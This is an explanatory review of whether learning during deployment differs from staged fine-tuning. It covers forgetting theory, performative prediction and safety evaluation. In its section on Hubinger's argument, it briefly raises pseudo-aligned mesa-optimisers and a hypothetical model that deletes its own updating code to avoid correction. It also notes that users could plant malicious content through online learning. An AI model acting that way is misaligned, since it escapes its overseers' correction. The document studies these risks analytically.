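# Whether learning during deployment is merely more fine-tuning

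## Fine-tuning in stages, learning during deployment, and the two views

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models before releasing them, and a released model normally stops learning. A user can correct the same mistake repeatedly and see it again in the next conversation. Deployment-time learning, which would change this, is any change to a model's internal parameters that comes from data gathered while the model is in use.

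Researchers disagree about how much learning during deployment would differ from fine-tuning, in which developers retrain their models in separate rounds. A large literature describes how fine-tuning affects a model's knowledge, skills and safety. That literature already covers learning during deployment if it is only a longer series of such rounds. Otherwise, findings about fine-tuned models may mislead developers and regulators once retraining continues indefinitely.

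### How a language model learns

What a network has learned sits in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Training changes them through gradient updates. For a small batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are poor. It then works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves it a small step that way:

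$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Pretraining repeats this operation over a very large body of text. A fine-tuning stage is a bounded round of further training on a chosen dataset. It ends in a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that developers can test before release. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of answers for the model to imitate, and each update makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or another model rates them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. This kind of reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning data that the current version of the model produced.

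Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, LoRA trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

New training can also cause forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge, skill or behaviour. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, describes the two problems as interference in opposite directions, with later tasks disrupting earlier ones in forgetting and earlier learning hindering later tasks in loss of plasticity. A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which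 mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data.

### The usual cycle and the alternative

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares this cycle with learning during deployment, using a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. In the usual cycle, developers train CodeBot on code up to a cutoff date, and users work with the same frozen weights for months after its release. During that time, the developers collect feedback, then train and test a second version to replace the first. CodeBot changes only when a new version is released, so people use the same model that evaluators tested.

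In the alternative, CodeBot's weights are never frozen and change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By the sixth month, the model differs from both the first month's model and the one the evaluators tested, which is why the Initiative argues that evaluations expire. In January 2026, the Initiative considered such learning still some way off for frontier models, though the company behind the coding editor Cursor has updated one of its models from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

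### Weights, notes and documents

Many products already seem to learn. A chatbot recalls a user's name, or a coding agent keeps a file of lessons from earlier sessions. The model's weights don't change in these cases. The software puts text in the context window, which is the text the model can read at once, and the model rereads it each time. Retrieval systems do the same with documents relevant to the question. Samuel Knoche notes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that whatever a model picks up in its context is lost when the conversation ends.

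Inconsistent usage causes a good deal of confusion here. "Continual learning" is the broader term. *Panini* (2026) classes learning from the context as a non-parametric form of it, meaning that the parameters don't change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* also divides continual learning into levels according to what changes, beginning with the context. In this dispute, deployment-time learning covers only changes to weights. There is a practical reason for the narrower sense. A developer can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a set of weights.

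When a system improves in use, experimenters can test where the improvement is stored. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, recommends clearing the context, removing stored records, or restoring the old weights to see which makes the gain disappear. *Cortex* (2026), which is about moving material from the context into the weights, compares the original model without the material in its context, the original model with it, and the updated model without it. If the third scores about as well as the second, the knowledge has moved into the weights.

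In test-time training, a model keeps making gradient updates to some of its weights while it reads a long text. The effect resembles a long context if the system discards those updates at the end of the text, but it is deployment-time learning in the full sense if the system keeps them. Notes can also lead to weight changes later, if a developer trains the model on them.

### The two views

On the continuity view, deployment-time learning is sequential fine-tuning, and findings about fine-tuning carry over to it. The case starts from the update formula, which contains no term for when an update happens or where its data came from. An update from this morning's user correction is the same operation as an update from last year's dataset. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued along these lines that learning online amounts, at every step, to training on everything so far and then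 deploying. Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, offer a notation that fits the thought well. A learner passes through stages $1$ to $K$, and at each one an update operator $\mathcal{U}_k$ turns the previous state and the stage's training data into a new state:

$$\theta_k = \mathcal{U}_k(\theta_{k-1}, \mathcal{D}_k)$$

The operator may change weights, edit a prompt, write to an external memory or do nothing. If each stage is a single conversation, the same equation describes a model that learns from its users.

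The best empirical support for continuity is that training language models in stages already works. Models go through pretraining, often an intermediate "midtraining", then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on data that differ enormously between stages. As Lampinen points out, this would fail if each stage badly damaged the results of the one before. He credits scale above all, since larger networks have less interference between tasks, pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch, and the benefit of pretraining grows with size. This is good evidence about a handful of stages but weaker evidence about thousands, because developers choose the data for each stage, adjust the mixture when something breaks, and release only the runs that worked.

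Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) states the continuity view more bluntly. For a narrow task with a known format, such as summarising documents, the company sees little practical difference between ten fine-tunes of 100,000 examples each and one fine-tune of a million; if the data shift, one retrains, and "this is engineering, not research." Baseten sells infrastructure for this kind of retraining, so it has an interest in the conclusion. However, it considers the problem unsolved for a model that works like an employee, which would face tasks that nobody can list in advance and might have to follow an instruction permanently after receiving it once.

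The continuity view is less reassuring than it may seem, because if findings about fine-tuning carry over to learning during deployment, the worrying ones do too. One of these is that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

On the novelty view, updates that are unbounded, driven by users and interleaved with use produce effects that studies of fine-tuning stages do not predict. Its supporters can accept the formula and the notation, but they object to how the data is treated. Harrington and colleagues present the stages in a fixed order, each with its own training distribution. In deployment, $\mathcal{D}_k$ depends on $\theta_{k-1}$ because users react to the model's latest output, bring it more of the work it does well and stop bringing the work it does badly. Studies that fix the data beforehand could describe every step correctly and still provide little information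 about where the sequence ends up.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, imagines a base model that changes every day as it learns from millions of work sessions. Most proposals for regulation rely on a distinct moment between training and deployment, which would then disappear. He adds that almost all current alignment techniques aim to make one frozen set of weights behave well, and that a model that pools lessons across users lets any of them try to plant something malicious in it. Patel is forecasting, and he cites no experiment. Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue in more detail for similar worries in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts. Their third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, nevertheless describes learning on the job as "a new post-training phase with a different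 training objective". This wording treats learning on the job as a continuation of training, which suggests that the two camps differ less about what the process is than about which of its features matter.

### Four differences

The most obvious of these features is the length of the process. A fine-tuning stage ends, and developers can judge it by its last checkpoint. Continual learning, as Kumar and colleagues (2025) define it in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, has no end. The learner maximises its average reward over an infinite horizon, under a limit on computation. The main question for the two views is whether small effects accumulate. A loss too small to notice after ten stages becomes serious after ten thousand if each stage adds a similar amount, but stays negligible if it levels off. Experiments can address this question directly by varying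 the number of stages.

Learning during deployment also differs from fine-tuning in where the data comes from. A company that fine-tunes a model can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples that reinforce good behaviour. Subramani and colleagues stress that, by default, nobody selects deployment data with alignment in mind. They compare this to people paid by billable hours, who can become less honest about their time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this might happen with CodeBot. Users who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. Deliberate attacks would also be harder to catch, because an attacker in conversation can feed in harmful examples one at a time, whereas a fine-tuning service can filter a customer's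 whole dataset at once.

Older research offers limited guidance on this point. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the classical setting as updating parameters on off-policy data, meaning data the current model did not generate. Still, the contrast between fine-tuning in stages and learning during deployment is less sharp than it looks, because developers have long collected user feedback for the next fine-tuning stage, and a company could filter the data its model learns from in deployment.

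Interleaving, which means alternating learning and use in small steps, is the difference whose effect is hardest to predict. When a model serves many people, interleaving mixes data from different users and tasks over time, which could make deployment-time learning less damaging than the fine-tuning studies imply. Forgetting is worst when a network trains on one task and then on another, and Lampinen explains that interleaving brings the data closer to the evenly shuffled mixture on which networks learn best. He also reports an argument that loss of plasticity is partly an artefact of experiments with hard boundaries between tasks. But with short steps, each change in the model's behaviour also affects its training data sooner, and a personal model that learns from one user benefits little from mixing. Retraining every month, every day or after every message gives different amounts of interleaving,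 and there is no agreed point at which the process stops being fine-tuning. The short essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues, without data, that even monthly retraining on users' sessions is not continual learning.

Finally, a developer may or may not test a checkpoint between one update and the next. The developer can save the weights of a constantly changing model at noon every day, but there is little time to test them. In *Write small, learn forever*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2025), researchers at Baseten, wanted a model that "feels" as if it were updating continuously, in place of static snapshots from separate fine-tuning runs. The company has since described a pipeline, built with a firm called Trajectory, that merges the LoRA matrices from a finished training run into the base model and puts the result into service. Baseten allows minutes for this because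 the signal that prompted the retraining becomes outdated. Each update is a fine-tuning stage in the ordinary sense and ends in a checkpoint, but a two-week evaluation could not keep up with these updates.

These features can occur separately. A company might retrain on user data every night, indefinitely, and still test each version before release. Another might let a model update after every message for a single week and then restore the original weights. We can therefore conclude little about one feature from evidence about another. For example, an experiment that varies only the number of stages doesn't measure the effect of user-supplied data.

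### Bounded updates and a position in between

Subramani and colleagues call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. They consider a continual learner effective if it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before. Their definition is broader than deployment-time learning because the updates may be to notes, tools or the surrounding software as well as to weights.

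Subramani and colleagues distinguish bounded from unbounded updates. Updates are unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that went through extensive behavioural testing before deployment. Because the criterion is distance, even a million small updates count as bounded if something keeps the model near its tested state throughout. To limit drift, reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift limits that would trigger a new evaluation. The definition leaves open how to measure distance, and a small change in the weights need not mean a small change in behaviour. Subramani and colleagues also distinguish legible updates, such as text that a person can read, from inscrutable ones. They describe both distinctions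 as spectrums and consider the risks much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable. They find it plausible, though they are unsure how likely, that companies would keep unbounded learners mostly in-house and release tested snapshots of them, unless competition from open-source developers or pressure from regulators pushed them to do otherwise. The public would then use a fixed checkpoint while the model inside the company kept learning.

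The researcher Stephanie Chan takes an intermediate position. In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (slides dated February 2026), she presents fine-tuning as a present-day example of "weak continual learning" and puts learning from the context in the same class. She observes that most current methods work in a single step and do not build on earlier steps. She thinks catastrophic forgetting has become less of an issue, thanks to larger models, LoRA and replay. But she is concerned about the methods that keep models safe, because developers apply them before deployment, to a static model, and they are too expensive to repeat constantly. How serious this becomes depends, according to Chan, on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute.

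Chan uses fine-tuning results as warnings. Besides the work on harmless data that degrades safety, she cites a case in which training on a small amount of web text turned OpenAI's post-trained gpt-oss-20b into something like a raw pretrained model. If fine-tuning is the weak form of continual learning, a harm that appears after one modest stage is reason to expect the same harm from a longer process, unless interleaving or replay reduces it. Finding no harm after one stage is much weaker evidence of safety, because learning during deployment would run for far longer and on data that no developer had chosen.

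## The argument that learning online equals training in stages

Evan Hubinger stated the continuity view most concisely in a reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He was answering a question about mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if it behaves well on its training data although its objective differs from the one it was meant to learn. The questioner asked whether pseudo-aligned mesa-optimisers would still be a serious danger if developers kept updating them throughout deployment.

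Hubinger thought that online learning changed very little. A model that has learned online for $n$ steps is equivalent to one that trained for $n$ steps before its release, so online learning makes pseudo-alignment no less likely than ordinary training would. The only difference he granted is that people think of training as happening in a sandbox, sealed off from the world, and of online learning as happening outside one. He thought this made online learning more dangerous.

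Hubinger replied to the objection that the next update can correct a model that misbehaves. He argued that a catastrophic outcome is by definition one from which nobody can recover, so a correction afterwards comes too late. If a coding agent deletes the only copy of a company's database, an update can make the model less likely to delete another one, but it can't restore the first. His reply has less force for ordinary faults, such as a wrong fact or a needless refusal, where a model that improves overnight does less harm than one that stays frozen for six months. But Hubinger wanted worst-case guarantees, for which recoverable faults hardly matter. Another participant in the discussion imagined a model that performs well until it has a chance to edit its own code, then deletes the part that updates it, which would prevent any later correction.

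### What follows from the equation

The argument is easier to check in the notation of Harrington and colleagues, here with a single training procedure $U$ and with $w$ for the weights, which leaves $\theta$ free for an angle:

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, D_t)$$

Strictly, $w_t$ must also include anything the training program stores between updates, such as running averages of past gradients. Applying the equation $n$ times turns the starting weights and the datasets $D_0, \dots, D_{n-1}$ into $w_n$, whether or not people used the model between updates.

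Any result that holds for training on every finite sequence of datasets therefore also holds for a model that learns in deployment. This is true even if users produced the data in reaction to the model, because by step $n$ the data form one definite sequence. If researchers find a dataset that strips a model of its safety training, the same data from users would do the same damage, given the same weights and training procedure, but users might never supply such data.

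Much of what researchers know about fine-tuning does not hold for every sequence, because it depends on assumptions that the equation does not include. Often the assumption is that the data are fixed in advance, or at least drawn independently of the model's current weights. A result that holds on average over randomly ordered datasets can fail if the model's behaviour influences which dataset comes next.

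Many results also assume a known last step. Developers commonly lower the step size as a run approaches its planned end, which they can't do if no end is planned. Finally, findings about fine-tuned models tend to describe a checkpoint that a developer picked, whereas a model that learns in deployment serves its users at every $w_t$, including the bad ones.

Hubinger's conclusion should be read carefully for the same reason. The two models are equivalent only if the $n$ steps of training use the data that deployment would have produced, which a developer in a laboratory does not have. Training on other data could make pseudo-alignment more or less likely. His argument shows that learning online is not protective in itself, but not how well past fine-tuning runs predict the behaviour of a deployed learner.

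### Training as projection

Linear regression is simple enough for mathematicians to work out which results hold for every sequence of tasks and which depend on the order. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies such a model as it learns a series of tasks without replay or any other protection against forgetting. Each task consists of a matrix of inputs $X$ and a list of correct outputs $y$. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than a task can determine, so infinitely many settings fit each task perfectly. These settings form a flat set called the task's solution space.

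At each stage, gradient descent starts from the previous weights and runs until the error on the current task is zero. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the task's input vectors, and those vectors are perpendicular to the solution space. Training therefore ends at the nearest point of that space, which is to say that it projects the old weights onto it. Evron and colleagues also assume that at least one setting of the weights, $w^*$, solves all the tasks at once. With $P_t$ for the projection that belongs to the task at step $t$, the whole process becomes

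$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*)$$

A projection never lengthens a vector, so the distance to the shared solution $w^*$ never grows over any finite sequence of tasks. This would hold even if a hostile user chose each task after inspecting the weights. However, forgetting is a different quantity, which Evron and colleagues measure as the average squared error of the latest weights on all the tasks seen so far.

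*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in the linear case, a stage of training that fits a whole task to convergence is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. Stochastic gradient descent is the ordinary method of updating on one sample at a time. The result is a very literal version of Hubinger's equivalence, and it lets mathematicians use results about either process to study the other.

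### Two lines in a plane

A model with two weights shows how distance and forgetting can behave differently. Its weights are a point in a plane. If tasks A and B have one example each, the solutions of each task form a line, and the two lines cross at $w^*$ at some angle $\theta$. Suppose training on A has left the weights on A's line, at distance 1 from $w^*$. Training on B then moves them to the nearest point on B's line. The old weights, the new weights and $w^*$ form a right-angled triangle, so the new distance to $w^*$ is $\cos\theta$. Each later switch between the tasks multiplies the distance by $\cos\theta$ again.

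At 45 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is 0.707, and the distance halves every two projections. At 10 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is 0.985, and halving the distance takes 46 projections.

For inputs of length 1, the squared error on A is the squared distance from the weights to A's line. After $k$ projections, counting the first one onto A and ending on B, it equals

$$(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\,\sin^2\theta$$

| Rounds of A, then B | Distance to $w^*$ at 45° | Distance to $w^*$ at 10° | Squared error on A at 45° | Squared error on A at 10° |
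|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.985 | 0.250 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.177 | 0.926 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.022 | 0.845 | 0.0002 | 0.022 |

After one round, the error on A is $\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$, so forgetting is worst at 45 degrees. The error is zero at 0 degrees, where the tasks have the same solutions, and at 90 degrees, where training on B takes the weights straight to $w^*$. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues point out that this matches an earlier observation that neural networks forgot little when two tasks were very similar or very different.

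Repetition changes the ranking, and by the third round the pair at 10 degrees has the larger error because each switch moves the weights only slightly closer to $w^*$. The worst angle is about 17 degrees after six rounds and shrinks towards zero with further rounds. Even so, the worst error over all angles falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$. When two lines are nearly parallel, the weights can fit both tasks well while staying far from the shared solution almost indefinitely.

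### Small steps that add up

A deployed model would seldom alternate between the same two tasks. A slow drift, in which each task differs slightly from the one before, is more realistic, and the same geometry covers it. If each new line passes through $w^*$ but is rotated 1 degree further than the last, each projection multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by $\cos 1°$, or 0.99985. After 90 such tasks, the weights are still 0.986 from $w^*$, on a line at right angles to the first one, and the squared error on the first task is 0.97 out of a possible 1. Yet after each update, the error on the previous task was only about 0.0003, so a developer who compared each checkpoint only with the one before it would have seen almost no forgetting.

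Evron and colleagues use the same idea to build their worst case. They keep consecutive tasks similar, so that the weights never get much closer to $w^*$, and put most of the tasks near the first, almost at right angles to the last. With $k$ tasks, each seen once, the average error can come within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its maximum. Small losses can therefore accumulate even in a model this simple, with no hostile data and with a perfect solution available throughout. The order of the tasks affects what the theory can rule out.

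### Cyclic and random orders

If $T$ tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, forgetting shrinks toward zero. Evron and colleagues showed that after $k$ updates it is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1, and that for some sets of tasks it is at least $T^2/(65k)$. In one of their demonstrations, with 128 tasks, forgetting also rises and falls within each cycle. A developer could release a checkpoint saved when forgetting was low, but people using a continuously updated model would also use it when forgetting was high.

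Later work explains when a cycle does better than this. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, study a procedure that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving linear equations one at a time, in a fixed order. It is the same projection process with one example per task. For inputs of length 1, they prove that the squared error summed over all the equations after $n$ full cycles is at most

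$$\frac{(r-1)\,S\,\lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2}{n}$$

Here $r$ is the number of independent equations, and $S$ is the sum, over every pair of tasks, of $\cos^2$ of the angle between their inputs. If all the inputs are at right angles to each other, $S$ is zero and one cycle solves every task. With 128 such tasks, a cycle takes 128 updates, while random draws would take about 695 on average to include every task. Yu and Diakonikolas conclude that the fixed cycle is faster than random order when the tasks are only weakly correlated. The sum $S$ is a simplification, and their sharper bounds also depend on the order of the tasks.

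When tasks overlap strongly, random order has a much better guarantee, and mathematicians have improved it quickly. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved the first bound that did not depend on the number of weights or tasks. It shrank as $k^{-1/4}$, so a tenfold reduction took 10,000 times as many tasks. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to $k^{-1/2}$, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) improved it to $k^{-3/4}$. A few months later, Dereziński and Dong reached $1/k$ in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026), with a proof that ChatGPT completed from a hint by Gemini.

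The most recent version is by Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. For linear regression tasks in random order, starting from zero weights, expected forgetting after $k$ tasks is at most

$$\frac{10\,R^2\,\lVert w^*\rVert^2}{k}$$

where $R$ measures the size of the inputs. If $R$ and the length of $w^*$ are both 1, that is 0.01 after 1,000 tasks and 0.001 after 10,000. No method can beat the $1/k$ rate in the worst case, according to Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*. They had reached that rate earlier with a penalty on moving the weights that grows from task to task. Plain training turns out to match it.

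This result is the strongest theoretical support for the continuity view. In this setting, forgetting fades over thousands of stages rather than adding up, even if nobody stores old data or knows when the sequence will end. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved that a random order makes forgetting vanish as the sequence grows, even when each task appears exactly once. Interleaving many users' data could bring a deployed model's training closer to a random order.

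The proof relies on the premise that tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Schliserman and Koren compare the real sequence of updates with a hypothetical one that omits a block of them. Under this premise, the shortened sequence has the same statistics as the real one at an earlier time, which lets them relate late errors to early ones. The comparison fails if the omitted updates would have changed which tasks came next, as they would if users reacted to the model.

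Choosing the next task deliberately can also go wrong. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines rules that always pick a task very unlike the current one. These orders often converge faster than random ones, but on some sets of tasks, a single pass leaves an error that does not fade however many tasks there are. Mixing in random choices restores the guarantee that the error fades as the number of tasks grows.

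The argument depends just as much on the premise of a shared solution, but users contradict one another and facts change. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues note that this premise excludes cases in which forgetting would be beneficial because a new task contradicts an old one. Schliserman and Koren allow for some conflict in their more general theorem. With a constant step size, their bound then has a second term, proportional to the step size and to how strongly individual tasks still push the weights away from the best compromise. A smaller step size shrinks this term, but more updates do not. The step size they recommend depends on the total number of updates, so the last step must again be known in advance. Shrinking the step size steadily over time would remove that requirement, but the model would then learn less and less from each new user.

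### What linear models leave out

A linear model's inputs are fixed numbers, whereas a neural network builds its own internal features, and training on a new task can change features that an older task depends on. Results for linear regression apply to very wide networks when those features barely change, but a language model's features are unlikely to change so little if it learns something substantial. Loss of plasticity also cannot occur in the linear theory, because every new task has an exact solution and training always reaches it.

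Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, study networks in which multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$, as is true of many networks without bias terms. They show that training with a very weak penalty on changes to the weights still amounts to projecting the weights onto each task's set of solutions. However, these sets can now be curved or in separate pieces, so the nearest solution may not be unique, and moving to it can take the weights further from a solution that works for every task.

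Their counterexample has four weights and two tasks. The model computes

$$f(x) = (u_1^2 - v_1^2)\,x_1 + (u_2^2 - v_2^2)\,x_2$$

and must give an output of at least 1 for both of two inputs, which are roughly $(0.11, 1)$ and $(0.11, -1)$. The first feature is weak but points the same way in both tasks, while the second is strong and points in opposite ways. A joint solution exists, and it requires a large $u_1$. Starting from zero weights, though, the nearest solution to the first task changes only the weights of the second feature. The nearest solution to the second task reverses that change, and $u_1$ stays at zero for ever. After every update, the loss on one task or the other is at least 1.5, while a model that always outputs zero has a loss of only 1.

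A linear model fitted exactly to the same two inputs would not have this problem. Its two solution lines cross at about 13 degrees, so alternating between the tasks slowly brings the weights to the joint solution. Schliserman and colleagues add that the failure does not depend on a single unusual dataset or on a task order chosen to cause it, and that a similar construction produces it from random starting weights within any fixed distance of zero.

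They also prove a more hopeful result for smooth networks of this kind. If the weights start close enough to a joint solution, forgetting shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, whether the tasks come in cyclic or random order. They suggest that this describes the fine-tuning of large pretrained models, which often have a small error on a task before any training on it. That is plausible for tasks that resemble the pretraining data, but less so for knowledge that is new to the model. The region where the guarantee holds also shrinks roughly with the square of the number of tasks, so, other things equal, it is about 12,000 times narrower for 1,000 tasks than for ten. Real networks may well tolerate starting points far outside this region, but the theorem gives no assurance for a model that learns from thousands of users.

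## Theory of learning without an end and from data the model influences

The best guarantees for tasks in random order require that the model have no influence on which task comes next. Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that drops this requirement. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with the example of a bank. If the bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model, some of the new data are outcomes the old model helped cause.

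The influence can also make the prediction wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) review of the field gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road and so fills it with drivers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) sorts such feedback loops by whether the model's decisions alter a person's characteristics, the outcome, or the data that the next model trains on. People who use a language model could produce all of these effects at once.

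### Retraining on data that the model has shaped

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights again, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that arises when a model with those weights is in use. In ordinary training, $\mathcal{D}$ is the same for every $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which a developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the weights with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys the new model:

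$$L_t(\theta) = \text{average of } \ell(z;\theta) \text{ over data from } \mathcal{D}(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{the minimiser of } L_t$$

Here $z$ is one example and $\ell$ is the loss on it. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a model under a condition on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the model moves the data. If two models' weights are a distance $d$ apart, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, where the difference is the average distance over which one would have to shift the examples to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when an example or the weights change by a given amount. The strong convexity $\gamma$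 is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward, so that it forms a bowl without a flat bottom. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

To see why, take two models a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so at any setting of the weights, the average gradients on the two sets of data differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. The best weights for one set have a gradient of zero on it, and therefore a gradient of at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ on the other. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the best weights for the other set are at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When that factor is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable one.

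### A model with one weight

Perdomo and colleagues show that the limit is exact with an example that needs only one weight. The model predicts a number $\theta$, the outcome is $a + \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is the squared difference. For this loss, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the threshold for $\varepsilon$ is 1. The best prediction for the next round is the outcome of the last one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = a + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

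Let $a = 1$ and $\theta_0 = 0$, and suppose the model is fine-tuned on a fixed dataset gathered from the starting model. Every outcome in the dataset is 1, so training gives $\theta = 1$, and further training on the same data leaves it there.

| Rounds of retraining | Data gathered once | New data each round, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | New data each round, $\varepsilon = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
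| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.998 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.000 | 1,164 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each round halves the model's distance from 2. With $\varepsilon = 1.1$, a perfect model also exists, at $-10$, where the outcome is $1 - 11 = -10$. But each round increases the model's distance from $-10$ by 10%.

All three columns use the same training procedure, as the continuity view says, and show the same results after one round. A laboratory that stopped there could not tell a harmless loop from a runaway one. In this example, a second round would distinguish them, because after an initial change of 1 the weight changes by 0.5 in the harmless loop and 1.1 in the runaway one. The ratio of the second change to the first is $\varepsilon$. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves more generally that if outcomes respond to the model linearly and with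 constant strength, three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. The method fails if the world also changes between rounds for other reasons, and the second round must use data from people who have reacted to the first round's model.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on 18,357 records from a real dataset. The applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model and diverged when they responded strongly. Retraining by single gradient steps also settled when responses were weak, although none of the settings met the theoretical condition for that method, so a loop that violates the condition may still settle.

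A model can settle under retraining without being good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A coding assistant whose users had stopped asking it about databases, for example, could look excellent on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues give another example, in which a model predicts a biased coin whose bias partly depends on the prediction. If the fixed part of the bias is 0.2 and the feedback is also 0.2, retraining settles at a weight of 0.25. The loss after deployment would be lowest at a weight of about 0.33, because more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by changing the outcome "steering", to distinguish it from learning.

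### Deep networks and strong feedback

A language model's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. This is a serious problem in a feedback loop, because without strong convexity repeated retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss $\beta y\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the outcome $y$ is $\varepsilon\theta$, and $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive. If $\theta$ starts positive, so does $y$, and the loss is lowest at $\theta = -1$. Moving $\theta$ there makes $y$ negative, so the next round of training moves $\theta$ to $1$. It then alternates between $-1$ and $1$ forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

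Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by comparing models by their predictions. Common losses are strongly convex in a network's predictions even if they are not in its weights. Retraining then settles on one set of predictions, or close to it, if the data change little enough when the predictions change. Mofakhami and colleagues must assume that a new model changes only how common each kind of example is. This assumption would fail if users discovered that a model could now draft contracts and began asking it for them. Each round of retraining must also find the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

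In *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, Li and Wai (2024) require neither and study ordinary stochastic gradient descent on smooth losses. Their guarantee is weaker. The model approaches a point where the average gradient on its own data is small, but this point need not be a minimum. The bound on the squared gradient levels off above zero, at order $\varepsilon$ if the developer deploys the model after every update and at order $\varepsilon^2$ if the developer makes many updates between deployments.

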